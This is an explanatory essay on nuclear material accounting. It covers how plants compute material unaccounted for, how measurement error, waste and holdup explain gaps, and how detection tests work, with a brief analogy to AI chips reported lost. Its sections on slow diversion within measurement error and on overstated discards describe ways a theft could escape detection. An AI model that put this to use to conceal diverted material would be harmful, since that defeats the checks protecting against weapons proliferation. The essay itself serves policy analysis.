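# Material Unaccounted For and Process-Loss Explanations, from Nuclear Plants to AI Chips

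## How a nuclear plant balances its books

Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the difference between the uranium or plutonium a plant should hold according to its records and the amount its staff find when they take stock. Nearly every plant that processes these metals has some MUF, because scales and laboratory tests are imperfect, material sticks to the inside of pipes, and some goes out with the waste. Theft would also add to MUF, and nobody can tell from the figure alone whether any material was stolen. It therefore matters how the operator explains the gap and whether anyone can check the explanation. A similar question arises when owners of advanced AI chips report them as failed, scrapped or lost.

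### Powder, scrap and sealed rods

A fuel plant turns enriched uranium into reactor fuel. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs, above its natural level of about 0.7%. Uranium enriched to 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and a bomb-maker could use it without enriching it further. The uranium usually arrives as uranium hexafluoride, a solid at room temperature that turns to gas when heated. Workers convert it into an oxide powder, press the powder into pellets and seal the pellets inside metal rods.

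Some uranium leaves the main line at every step. Pellets crack, powder spills, and grinding leaves a sludge. Much of this is scrap, which the plant can recycle. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants around the world, distinguishes clean scrap, which can go straight back into the process, from dirty scrap, which may need chemical treatment first. Some plants also recover uranium from scrap as a business. The Apollo plant in Pennsylvania, which by 1965 could not account for a significant quantity of enriched uranium, ran a scrap recovery business alongside its fuel work, according to a federal inquiry, *Inquiry into the Testimony of the Executive*.

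To find out how much uranium-235 a can of oxide powder holds, a technician weighs the powder and takes a sample, and a laboratory measures what fraction of the sample is uranium and what fraction of that uranium is uranium-235. If the powder weighs 10 kg, 88% of it is uranium and 93% of the uranium is uranium-235, the can holds 10 × 0.88 × 0.93, or about 8.2 kg, of uranium-235. An error in any of the three factors causes an error in the result, and so does a sample that doesn't represent the can. *Uncertain to Unambiguous* (Coleman, 2023), a guide from the fuel maker Westinghouse, treats the weighing, the sampling and the two analyses as separate measurement systems, each with its own uncertainty.

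Pellets are much easier to account for once they are inside a sealed rod with a serial number. The IAEA uses the term "items" for material in units that staff can identify individually. Loose powder, liquid and gas are bulk material, and so are pellets if the plant does not identify them individually. Staff can count items, but a count would not show whether someone had emptied one. J. T. Markin describes the extra check in the opening chapter of *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards*, a Los Alamos training manual that Pillay (1989) compiled. An inspector confirms that the seal is intact, or measures the item's weight or radiation and compares the result with the record. In a large store, the inspector does this for a random sample.

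Uranium can change from an item to bulk material in an afternoon. US regulations define an item as a discrete quantity or container that has a unique identity and is not undergoing processing (eCFR, *§ 74.4 Definitions*). A sealed can of uranium powder in a vault is an item, but when a worker opens it and tips the powder into a blender, the uranium becomes bulk material again. The quantity on an item's label comes from a measurement made while the material was still loose, and counting items carefully will not correct that measurement if it was wrong.

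### The balance and its sign

The arithmetic rests on conservation of mass. Over any period, the change in a plant's stock must equal what came in minus what went out. If the staff knew every quantity exactly, the two sides would agree. They have only measurements and estimates, so something is left over, and the leftover is the MUF:

MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − removals) − closing inventory

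The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be present. The closing inventory is the physical inventory, which the staff determine by counting and measuring the material present. Removals include shipments to customers and, under the US regulations, discarded waste and releases to the environment that have been measured. Unmeasured waste is not subtracted, so the book inventory still includes it.

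A positive MUF is an apparent loss and a negative MUF is an apparent gain. *Highly Enriched Uranium*, the US Department of Energy's history of the national stock, gives the Savannah River Site in South Carolina a cumulative MUF of minus 422 kg of uranium-235 up to 1996. The extra uranium cannot be real, so the figure must reflect errors in measurement, calculation or record-keeping, probably many of them. The department's net total for all its own sites is plus 1,611 kg, because apparent gains at some sites partly offset apparent losses of 2,048 kg at others. A spurious gain at one site can therefore hide a real loss at another, and the same can happen within a single plant.

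Each balance covers a defined area and a defined period. At US plants that make ordinary power-reactor fuel, the period is normally about a year, according to Coleman. When it ends, the staff adjust the books to match the physical inventory, which becomes the opening inventory for the next period. A kilogram that vanishes in March therefore appears as MUF only once, at the next stocktaking, and not in any later balance. Detecting a slow loss requires adding up the MUF over many periods, a sum the IAEA calls cumulative MUF.

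The normal MUF depends on the kind of material. If a plant holds only items, the MUF should be zero. *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) explanation of its rules for the plants it licenses, calls any other result at such a plant a serious problem, because either an item is missing or the bookkeeping is bad. If the books list 400 rods and the rack holds 399, measurement error can't explain the difference. For bulk material, both the NRC and the IAEA expect a nonzero MUF. A powder-handling plant that reported exactly zero every year would be unusual, and a likely reason would be that somebody had calculated one of the entries (the waste, say) by subtraction instead of measuring it.

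In the United States, MUF is called "inventory difference". The Department of Energy and the NRC adopted this term in 1978 to replace "material unaccounted for", but did not change the calculation. The department's history gives only a vague reason, "to clarify the intent and understanding of this terminology". An official report had already used the new term in its title in August 1977. The new term is milder because it describes the result of a subtraction and no longer states that material is unaccounted for. The IAEA and most other countries kept MUF.

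### Five kilograms of waste

A hypothetical plant starts the year empty, receives 1,000 kg, and ships 900 kg as finished fuel. All quantities are in kilograms of uranium-235. At the end of the year, the staff find 88 kg in the stores and process tanks. The plant also sent away 5 kg in drums of contaminated rags and filters, but nobody entered the drums in the records. The first column below shows the result. In the second, a clerk has found the drum measurements and entered them. In the third, a crew has also opened the ventilation ducts, measured 4 kg in the dust, and added it to the physical inventory.

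| | Waste left out | Waste entered | Duct dust also counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Receipts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shipments | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Measured discards | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Book inventory | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Physical inventory | 88 | 88 | 92 |
| **MUF** | **12** | **7** | **3** |
| Total loss | 12 | 12 | 8 |

The MUF has fallen from 12 kg to 3 kg only because people learned more about the uranium and recorded it on a different line of the accounts. The uranium in the drums and the dust has not moved.

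Total loss is receipts minus shipments minus physical inventory, before deducting known losses. (This plant started empty; otherwise its opening inventory would be added to receipts.) A measured discard is material that the operator has taken off the books because it left as waste. The IAEA accepts an estimate of the amount if it is based on measurements, and the Department of Energy also uses the term "normal operating loss". Holdup is material left in pipes, ducts, filters and other equipment, like the dust in the example. It is still in the plant, so counting it lowers both the total loss and the MUF. The MUF is the loss that remains after holdup is counted and measured discards are deducted.

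So two people can quote losses of 12 kg and 7 kg for the same plant in the same year and both be right. Joy's *Instructions and Guidance for Completing Physical Inventory Summary Reports* lists shipments, measured discards and the inventory difference as separate entries on the US inventory form. Anyone who reads only the inventory difference can miss large losses recorded elsewhere. Between 1945 and 1996 the United States wrote off about 4.9 tonnes of uranium-235 in HEU as normal operating losses, while the cumulative inventory difference was about 3.2 tonnes, so more than half of the combined amount was never in the MUF.

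Moving a kilogram from the MUF to the discards doesn't establish where it went. If the drums in the example held 2 kg, somebody wrote down 5, and a thief had the other 3, the second column would look exactly the same. The IAEA lists overstated discards among the ways to conceal such a theft. A low MUF shows only that the entries add up, and they can add up even when some are false. Recording a known theft also lowers the MUF. The IAEA's "other loss" category of recorded removals covers accidents and theft, so an operator who discovers that 7 kg has been stolen and properly records it will reduce the MUF by 7 kg.

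### Why a fraction of a percent matters

The 3 kg left over in the example is 0.3% of what the plant received, a discrepancy that would cause little concern in most industries. Nuclear inspectors, however, have to compare it with the amount needed for a bomb. For planning, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for HEU. It includes an allowance for the material that a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose in processing, so it differs from the critical mass, which is the least that will sustain a chain reaction.

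The amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't depend on the size of the plant. If the invented plant handled 10,000 kg a year instead of 1,000, the same 0.3% would be 30 kg, more than a significant quantity. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 0.3% when a uranium fuel plant closes its balance (in kilograms, that uncertainty is called sigma MUF). So at a large enough plant, ordinary measurement error can equal the amount of uranium needed for a bomb.

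Small gaps also add up. A plant with an apparent loss of 5 kg a year reaches a significant quantity in five years, even if no single balance is alarming. The US total of 3.2 tonnes is more than 120 significant quantities. That total covers half a century of often poor measurement, so it is no reason to think that 120 bombs' worth of uranium is in the wrong hands, but it does show roughly how much material the innocent explanations have to account for.

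### Three explanations and a fourth possibility

The Department of Energy's history gives three reasons for a gap, the same ones operators usually offer. The first is measurement error. Repeated measurements of the same thing give different answers, and a biased instrument errs in the same direction every time. The second is waste that nobody measured, or that somebody measured too low. Even tiny amounts matter, because unrecorded waste always raises the MUF and so never averages out. The third is holdup that the books do not fully reflect. The department concedes that more accurate figures come only when workers decontaminate the building.

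The fourth possibility is diversion, the secret removal of material from its declared use. The culprit might be an employee with a few grams in a pocket, or a government that is taking uranium from its own civil plant. With diversion included, and leaving aside false entries in the records, the MUF breaks down like this:

MUF = net measurement and recording error + unrecorded waste + growth in uncounted holdup + diversion

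Only the growth in holdup counts, because uranium that the staff missed at both the opening and the closing inventory cancels out. The stocktaking gives only the number on the left, not the four terms on the right. Two of those terms can be negative, because errors can produce an apparent gain and a thorough cleaning can recover holdup from earlier years. If a thief took 10 kg in a year when the errors came to minus 10 kg, the MUF would be zero. The NRC says that even a zero difference is no evidence that a theft has not occurred, and that a large positive difference does not necessarily mean that any material is gone.

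In practice, the procedure described in the department's history favors technical explanations. Staff consider diversion when they cannot reasonably attribute the difference to measurement uncertainty or another acceptable technical cause. They also look for signs of a security breach or an insider at work, and if they find none, they treat a malicious explanation as less likely.

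## Measurement error and how large a gap it can explain

Measurement error is the easiest innocent explanation for MUF to quantify in advance. Plant staff know roughly how accurate each scale and laboratory method is, so they can calculate sigma MUF, the standard deviation that measurement error alone would give the MUF, and compare the actual MUF with it. The error stays within one standard deviation about two times in three, and within two about 95% of the time. A MUF far outside that range needs some other explanation. At the largest plants, the range is many times larger than the amount of material needed for a bomb.

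### Where the errors come from

The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) contains the current benchmarks for each kind of measurement. These non-binding values are the uncertainties that an ordinary plant laboratory or a visiting inspector should achieve on a single measurement under normal conditions. The agency's analysts start from more than 30 years of paired results, in which an operator and an inspector measured the same material, and outside experts then review the figures. Until recently the experts did this about once a decade, but the review is now continuous, according to Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues (2024), in *International Target Values*.

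The table gives a selection, as percentages of the measured value and at one standard deviation. Systematic error is another name for bias.

| Step | Material or instrument | Random | Systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Electronic balance, up to 20 kg | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Volume | Main accounting tank, new large plant | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Volume | Main accounting tank, older plant | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sampling | Uranium oxide powder | 0.2 | not set |
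| Sampling | Dirty scrap | 10 | not set |
| Sampling | Dissolved spent fuel | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chemical analysis | Uranium by titration | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Isotopic analysis | HEU by mass spectrometer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Isotopic analysis | HEU oxide by portable detector | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Weighing is rarely a major source of error. Volume is harder to measure accurately, because technicians have to derive it from the liquid's pressure, density and temperature, using a calibration curve for that tank. Sampling error depends mostly on how well mixed the material is. A few grams from a well-blended can of powder represent the can to within about 0.2%, but a sample of dirty scrap can easily be off by 10%. Sampling can also err consistently in one direction. At a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel to extract its plutonium, air lifts the sample out of the tank and some of the liquid evaporates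 on the way, leaving the sample slightly too concentrated.

In the laboratory, a chemist finds the uranium content by titration, adding a reagent of known strength until the reaction is complete. A mass spectrometer then turns atoms from the sample into ions and separates them by mass to measure the isotope proportions. A portable detector can estimate the enrichment from gamma rays without anyone opening the can, but its error is 20 to 30 times larger.

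### Random error and bias

Laboratories usually prefer to quote a single overall uncertainty, and at a meeting on the 2010 edition of the target values, some participants questioned why the IAEA still listed two components. The agency's evaluators answered that they add up thousands of measurements to close a balance, and that the two kinds of error add up differently. The participants agreed to keep both columns and add a third for the total.

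Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, sets out the usual model. MAPIT is simulation software from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. The measured value is

measured = true × (1 + r + s)

where r is the random error, which takes a new value at every measurement, and s is the systematic error, which keeps the same value until someone recalibrates the instrument. Repeating a measurement and averaging the results shrinks r but leaves s as it was.

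A can of HEU powder holding 8.2 kg of uranium-235 shows the difference. Independent errors combine by squaring, adding and taking the square root. With the target values for weighing, sampling and titration, the random error is √(0.02² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or 0.22%, which is 18 grams. The systematic error is √(0.02² + 0.1²), or 0.10%, which is 8 grams. (The isotopic error hardly matters here. The target applies to the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, and when 93% of the uranium is already uranium-235, a small error in the ratio barely changes that share.)

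If the same staff measure many such cans with the same equipment, the random errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of cans. The bias is the same for every can, so its total grows in proportion to the number of cans.

| Cans | Uranium-235 | Total random error | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 kg | 0.018 kg (0.22%) | 0.008 kg (0.10%) |
| 100 | 818 kg | 0.18 kg (0.02%) | 0.8 kg (0.10%) |
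| 1,000 | 8,184 kg | 0.6 kg (0.007%) | 8 kg (0.10%) |

From the fifth can onward, the total bias is larger than the total random error. At about 3,000 cans, a bias of 0.1% adds up to 25 kg, a significant quantity, while the random error is still only about 1 kg. A large plant therefore gains little from measuring each batch more carefully with the same instruments.

Recalibration helps because it changes the bias, so errors from different calibrations can partly cancel. If the staff recalibrated after every 100 cans and each calibration had its own independent error, the total bias over 1,000 cans would fall from about 8 kg to less than 3 kg. But if the certified value of the reference material they calibrate against is wrong, every recalibration will repeat that error.

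Bias also matters only where measurement systems disagree. Suppose a plant weighs everything on one scale that reads 0.1% high. It records receipts of 1,000 kg as 1,001, shipments of 900 kg as 900.9 and the remaining 100 kg as 100.1, so the MUF is zero. If the supplier weighed the receipts on an accurate scale instead, the plant would show an apparent gain of 1 kg.

### From single errors to sigma MUF

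If the errors in the four terms of the balance are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add, including for the terms that the formula for MUF subtracts:

σ²(MUF) = σ²(opening) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(removals) + σ²(closing)

For a term made up of n equal batches, each measured once under one calibration, the variance is

σ² = quantity² × (random² ÷ n + bias²)

If staff measure the opening and closing inventories with the same instruments and do not recalibrate in between, the same bias affects both, and much of it cancels in the subtraction. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* therefore subtracts 2 × opening inventory × closing inventory × bias² from the variance of MUF. When the two inventories are equal, their biases cancel completely and only their random errors remain. The paper makes no such correction for receipts and removals, whose errors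 it treats as independent of each other.

Suppose that the hypothetical plant with 5 kg of waste has a single 20 kg lot of dirty scrap in its 88 kg closing stock. Suppose also that the waste measurements are accurate to within 20% and all other measurements to within 0.1%.

| Term | Quantity (kg) | Relative error | Standard deviation (kg) | Variance (kg²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
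| Receipts | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shipments | 900 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Measured discards | 5 | 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clean closing stock | 68 | 0.1% | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| Dirty scrap in closing stock | 20 | 10% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| **MUF** | | | **2.6** | **6.8** |

More than half of the variance comes from 20 kg of scrap, 2% of what the plant received. Cleaning and blending the scrap before sampling it would reduce sigma MUF more than buying a better scale for the receipts.

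After this plant recorded its waste drums in its accounts, its MUF was 7 kg, or 2.7 standard deviations. Measurement error alone would produce an apparent loss that large less than once in 200 balances. After the crew measured the dust in the ducts, 3 kg remained unaccounted for. That is just over one standard deviation, which measurement error could easily explain, although a theft could also explain it.

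Sigma MUF covers only the errors included in its calculation. A transposed digit in the ledger, an unmeasured drum or an unsuspected bias can each push the MUF beyond it.

### The alarm test

The usual test raises an alarm when the MUF exceeds k times sigma MUF. The choice of k fixes how often the alarm goes off when nothing is missing. With k = 1.645, measurement error alone triggers an alarm in 5% of balances. The alarm threshold at the hypothetical plant is then 4.3 kg.

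If someone has removed a quantity M, the whole distribution of possible MUF values shifts upward by M, and the chance of an alarm becomes

chance of detection = Φ(M/σ − k)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A removal of 1.645 sigma has a 50% chance of setting off the alarm, and one of 3.29 sigma has a 95% chance. The removal of 25 kg from the hypothetical plant, where sigma is 2.6 kg, would be almost certain to do so.

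In 1977 an IAEA advisory group, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, proposed numerical goals for detection, which the agency accepted as provisional guidelines, not requirements (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The group recommended a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the removal of a significant quantity, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. Whether a plant can meet both goals depends mainly on its size. The next table assumes one balance a year, a sigma MUF of 1% of the plutonium passing through in a year, and a k of 1.645. The significant quantity is 8 kg.

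| Plutonium per year | Sigma MUF | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg | Loss with a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 kg | 0.8 kg | over 99.9% | 2.6 kg |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 26% | 26 kg |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 6% | 263 kg |

Spent fuel is about 1% plutonium, so the middle row is about the size of a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The last row is a large commercial plant. At that size, the alarm goes off 6% of the time when 8 kg is missing and 5% of the time when nothing is missing, so it is almost useless for detecting an 8 kg loss.

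Lowering the threshold doesn't make the test reliable. If inspectors at the large plant accepted false alarms in 20% of balances, they would detect the loss of 8 kg 23% of the time. At the pilot plant, the same change would raise detection from 26% to 56%. But Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, point out that false alarms interrupt production, and that operators who get too many may start to ignore them or switch the detection system off. Lyman had earlier argued for accepting more false alarms, on the grounds that people accepted much stricter airport screening after the attacks of September 2001.

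When theft is rare, even a good test produces mostly false alarms. If someone steals a detectable amount in one of every thousand balance periods, and the test has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, about 98 of every 100 alarms will be false. Staff who assume that an alarm is probably an error will usually be right, but a thief can exploit that assumption.

### Miller's argument about large plants

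Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described the problem in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a research group in Washington. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, summarizes and updates the argument. Miller's example was the Rokkasho plant in Japan, designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. A significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, is about 0.1% of what such a plant separates annually, and the IAEA put the error in closing the balance at 1%, ten times as much. If the accounts showed 8 kg missing, nobody could say with confidence whether the cause was diversion or ordinary measurement error.

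Miller's figure for the smallest loss that inspectors could expect to detect at Rokkasho was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. It comes from the formula

E = 3.29 × δ × A

where δ is the relative error, A is the plutonium passing through between stocktakings, and 3.29 is the multiple of sigma that gives a 95% chance of detection with 5% false alarms. The figure implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes, which is why it is slightly below the 263 kg in the table. Miller held that the detection goals were a fair standard by which to judge safeguards, partly because national accounting systems needed to be strict enough to deter thieves inside the plant.

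The IAEA had already conceded that it could not meet the goal of detecting one significant quantity at such plants, so it judged operators' balances against a looser standard based on E, the accountancy verification goal. By 1991, the agency had dropped the term from its criteria. Lyman notes that some people presented the removal as a tightening of standards, but suspects that it also spared the agency an embarrassing number.

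James Lovett, a former IAEA official who had coordinated the agency's research on safeguards for reprocessing, argued in Physics and Society (1990) that the 1% figure was already too pessimistic because it rested on estimates of measurement capability from the late 1960s. The agency had decided in the mid-1980s not to update its goal, reasoning that a stricter one would penalize operators for measuring well. Lovett thought 0.3% was a reasonable estimate of what plants could achieve, which would lower the detectable loss from 250 kg to 75 kg, though he called this "not worth a gold star".

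In both papers, Lyman finds no sign that measurement error has fallen, because the IAEA's expected error for a reprocessing plant was still 1% in 2001. This is weak evidence, because the IAEA says that its whole-balance figures reflect what operators could achieve several decades ago and that nobody has revised them since. The same caution applies to its 0.3% figure for uranium fuel plants.

The 2022 target values allow a rough update. For the dissolved fuel entering a modern plant, the systematic errors are 0.1% for volume, 0.2% for sampling and 0.2% for the plutonium analysis, which combine to 0.3%. For the plutonium oxide leaving it, weighing and titration give about 0.15%. Random errors largely average out over a year's batches. The combined error is then about 0.34% of throughput, or 27 kg at a plant separating 8 tonnes a year, without counting the error in measuring waste or the material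 still in process. A loss would have to reach about 88 kg to have a 95% chance of detection, and a loss of 8 kg would have a 9% chance. So Miller's number was probably about three times too high for a plant with modern instruments, but the conclusion still holds. A 95% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss from one annual balance would require an overall error of 0.03%, which is smaller than the target for the chemical analysis alone.

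Better instruments have also helped least with the most impure material. Miller had named the measurement of plutonium in waste as one of three improvements that could change the assessment, alongside lower error in the main process and weekly balances. New neutron detectors later improved measurements of clean, well-characterized material. But moisture and light elements in impure scrap produce extra neutrons, and for heavily contaminated scrap at Tokai in Japan the precision was only 10 to 50%, against an international standard of 4%. Press reports put the plutonium in the Tokai scrap at 100 to 150 kg. At 10%, the error on 150 kg is 15 kg, or nearly two significant quantities, and Lyman calculates that a loss would have to exceed six significant quantities before inspectors could be 95% sure of it. The IAEA wanted the operator to purify the scrap chemically so that a laboratory could measure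 it properly, and in 1998 the agency reported a five-year program to do something similar.

### Closing the balance more often

The error in a balance depends on how much material passes through between stocktakings. A plant that separates 8 tonnes in 50 working weeks handles 160 kg a week, and 1% of that is 1.6 kg. If weekly stocktaking added no error of its own, the detectable loss would be about 5 kg, and inspectors could catch the removal of a significant quantity within a week, as Miller pointed out in 1990. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, because staff have to clean out the equipment, measure what they find and resolve discrepancies.

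One way around this is near-real-time accounting, in which the staff estimate the material in process while the plant is running and close a balance every few days. Lovett argued that at any moment most of the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is in buffer tanks, where instruments can measure its volume and concentration, and that the staff can estimate the rest from the concentration of the solution entering each stage. His article in Physics and Society cites an estimate by Gupta and Bicking that, even with the traditional 1% error, such a system could detect a loss of 18 kg in one week or 24 kg over a year. Lovett thought that with a 0.3% error it should be able to detect a loss of 8 kg, though he admitted that scaling the results down in proportion was not strictly correct. He still considered the safeguards then in use ineffective, and blamed politics more than technology.

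The weekly figure is plausible, but the annual one is hard to reconcile with a result by Avenhaus and Jaech that Sandia National Laboratories describes. They looked for the test most likely to detect a loss over a fixed period, given a fixed false-alarm rate and no knowledge of how the thief spread out the removals. For a slow loss, the best test adds up all the intermediate MUFs and checks the total, which amounts to ignoring the intermediate balances. Dividing the plant into smaller accounting areas doesn't help either. Their analysis covered only random errors, but Burr and Hamada later found that including systematic errors did not remove the limitation.

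For example, suppose that a loss has a 95% chance of detection in a single annual balance, and that measurement errors are purely random and independent from month to month. If the staff test each month separately and keep the false-alarm rate at 5% for the whole year, they need a higher threshold each month, about 2.6 standard deviations. A thief who takes everything in one month is certain to trigger an alarm. But if the thief takes one-twelfth each month, the chance of any alarm during the year falls from 95% to about 44%. Frequent balances help the staff identify when and where material went missing and catch a sudden loss sooner, but they make a slow loss harder to detect.

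Such systems may also not work as their operators describe. In 2001 officials of the British operator BNFL and of Euratom, the European inspectorate, wrote that near-real-time accounting was "fully operational" at the Thorp reprocessing plant. A pipe there later leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and about eight months passed before anyone noticed the loss. The accounting staff noticed it before the safety instruments gave any warning, so the system was of some use. But Lyman doubts that inspectors who missed a loss of 190 kg for that long would have detected a loss of 8 kg.

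### Taking a little at a time

A thief can lower the risk of detection by taking small amounts over time, each well within the measurement error. At the pilot plant, where sigma is 8 kg a year, someone who takes 8 kg a year (about 150 grams a week) has a 26% chance of setting off the alarm at any one annual balance. Cochran concludes that a government could divert a significant quantity without detection in a year from a pilot plant, or in about a month from a large commercial plant. The arithmetic supports the claim about the large plant, but the claim about the pilot plant is too strong. If the error is 0.5%, the lower end of Cochran's range, the chance of an alarm there rises to 64%, which might deter a government with much to lose.

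The simplest way to look for a slow loss is to track cumulative MUF, the running total of MUF over time. Over n years, the total lost to a steady theft grows by a factor of n, while the combined effect of independent errors grows only by a factor of √n. At the pilot plant with 1% error, a test of the total would have a 64% chance of detecting the theft after four years and a 95% chance after eleven. At the large plant, it would take more than a thousand years to have a 95% chance of detecting the same theft of 8 kg a year.

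If the errors instead come from a bias that stays the same from year to year, the cumulative error grows as fast as the theft, and adding more years doesn't help. A steadily climbing cumulative MUF shows that something is wrong, but a receiving-dock scale that reads 0.5% high produces the same straight line as steady theft, so someone has to check the scale to tell them apart.

Page's trend test checks for a change in the pattern. The analyst keeps a running score, adding the latest MUF at each balance, expressed in standard deviations, and subtracting a fixed allowance. If the score falls below zero, they reset it to zero so that an old apparent gain cannot offset a new loss. The test raises an alarm when the score passes a set level. For example, with an allowance of 0.5, successive values of 0.9, 1.2, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.0 give scores of 0.4, 1.1, 1.4, 2.2 and 2.7. None of the five values alone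 would have triggered the ordinary test at 1.645, but the score keeps rising.

Successive MUFs are correlated because the closing inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next, so an error in measuring it pushes one MUF up and the other down. Analysts first correct for this correlation and rescale the series so that, if there is no loss, its values are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. They have to estimate the correlation, and the values are unreliable until enough balances have accumulated.

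Lovett described the test as a check on whether the slope of the cumulative MUF is changing. This may partly explain Gupta and Bicking's optimistic annual figure. If analysts treat a steady slope as the plant's normal bias, they remove much of the error that makes an annual balance so weak. But a theft that began before the first balance and continued at a constant rate would then look like part of that bias.

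### A simulated theft

Analysts use simulated thefts to estimate detection rates, because measuring the rate at a real plant would require a few hundred actual thefts. The tutorials for MAPIT use an imaginary uranium fuel plant that runs for 270 days and closes a material balance about every 17 days. They give quantities in kilograms of total uranium, which are not directly comparable with the 25 kg of uranium-235 in a significant quantity.

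In one exercise, Shoman sets the random and systematic errors at every measuring point to 3%, and sigma MUF settles at about 600 kg. Reducing the errors to 1% at two points, the cylinders of uranium coming in and the fuel pins going out, cuts it to about 210 kg, because most of the uranium passes through those points. After that, errors elsewhere in the plant matter about as much, so improving the same two measurements again would reduce sigma MUF by less.

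The next exercise, Sandia National Laboratories' *Exercise 3*, adds a uranium theft that starts about 1,010 hours into the run and lasts about 100 hours. With 3% errors, the MUF charts look the same as without the theft. With 0.5% errors at every point, the MUF jumps visibly in the period of the theft.

A theft can cause a visible jump on a chart and still not be detected reliably. Shoman also simulates the plant without any theft and finds the Page's test score that only 5% of runs exceed. When that score is the alarm threshold, the test raises an alarm in roughly 50 to 60% of runs with the theft, still at 0.5% error. A plant that accepted one false alarm every 20 years would therefore miss the theft almost half the time. These conditions are favorable, because the software draws its errors from distributions the analyst has specified, while a real plant also has errors that nobody has thought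 of.

### Cameras and seals

The remaining reply to Miller is to rely less on measurement. A seal on a tank is either intact or broken, and it works equally well whether the plant separates 80 kg of plutonium a year or 8,000. Reprocessing plants have put seals on tanks of plutonium solution, and some use cameras to monitor spent fuel as it moves from the storage pool to the cell where machines chop it up. Kuperman and colleagues agree that these measures are useful but argue that they can't replace accounting, because too much of a reprocessing plant consists of pipes, valves, pumps and tanks that cameras and seals can't cover.

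Since the 1990s the IAEA has also searched for secret facilities where a government could turn diverted material into a weapon. If it concludes that a country has none, it may relax its accounting checks at the declared plants. Kuperman and colleagues object that this requires great confidence that no secret plant exists and that nobody has shipped the material to another country. The approach also offers little protection against an employee who steals plutonium for a terrorist group, which could use it without a large facility.

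Rokkasho, whose safeguards system took more than a decade to develop, has been the main test of all these measures together. The system's designers called open cooperation by the operator and the government the most important factor in its success, but that cooperation can't be relied on if the government is the suspected thief. To save money, the IAEA agreed to share an on-site laboratory with the operator instead of having its own. Lyman found no account of the system published up to 2005 that claimed it could meet the goal of detecting 8 kg.

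## Holdup in pipes, ducts and glove boxes

When measurement error is too small to explain a gap, an operator can still argue that the missing material is stuck inside the equipment. Inspectors can check this explanation more directly than most, because someone can open the equipment and look. At a Japanese fuel plant in the 1990s, the check took more than two years and was part of a $100 million refit. Up to 10 kg of plutonium was still unaccounted for afterward.

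### How material gets stuck

Much of the holdup is dust. Workers handle plutonium powder in glove boxes, sealed cabinets with built-in gloves, and fans draw air out of each box through filters and ducts. Fine particles travel with the air and settle where it slows down, or cling to the walls because of static electricity. In liquid processes, uranium that should have solidified in one vessel sometimes solidifies in a pipe downstream, and sludge collects in tanks and in dead legs, stretches of pipe with no flow. Some compounds react with equipment surfaces and become very hard to remove. In enrichment plants, uranium hexafluoride gas reacts with moisture and forms a solid on nearby surfaces.

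In the Los Alamos training manual, Pillay and R. R. Picard give rough quantities for a uranium fuel plant. Pipes that carry uranium solution normally retain about 1 gram per meter. A precipitator, the vessel in which a reagent turns dissolved uranium into a solid, retains about 1% of a batch. On several occasions the deposits grew thick enough to block the flow, and precipitators then held 5 to 8% of a batch.

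Deposits in a filter grow until someone replaces it, but in other equipment they level off. Pillay and Picard describe an experimental furnace in which holdup of uranium rose quickly at first, a stage they call "plating out", and then fluctuated around a steady level. When about 40 kg had passed through, the experimenters raised the temperature from 700 to 900°C, and the holdup began to rise again.

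Only growth in uncounted holdup adds to MUF, so this pattern affects some years much more than others. Suppose a new production line absorbs 5 kg in its first year and none later, and nobody measures the deposit. The MUF is plus 5 kg in the first year and zero in the second and third. If a crew cleans the line in the fourth year and recovers everything, the MUF is minus 5 kg. A thief who knew when the cleaning was due could take 5 kg that year and leave the MUF at zero.

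Material sometimes collects where nobody expects it. In 2016, staff at Westinghouse's fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina, found a large accumulation of uranium-bearing material in a rooftop scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust air. The main operations stopped for months while the company looked for the cause and for similar deposits elsewhere, according to GAIN's *Nuclear Material Holdup Modeling and Measurement Campaign* (2022), a project summary from a US nuclear research program. Three years later, specialists met at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to discuss a series of such discoveries and blamed most of them on process changes that nobody had fully assessed, as Lousteau and Hunneke (2020) report in *Workshop on Improving Holdup Monitoring in the US*. Engineers tended to decide that material could not plausibly collect in a given spot and never revisit that decision.

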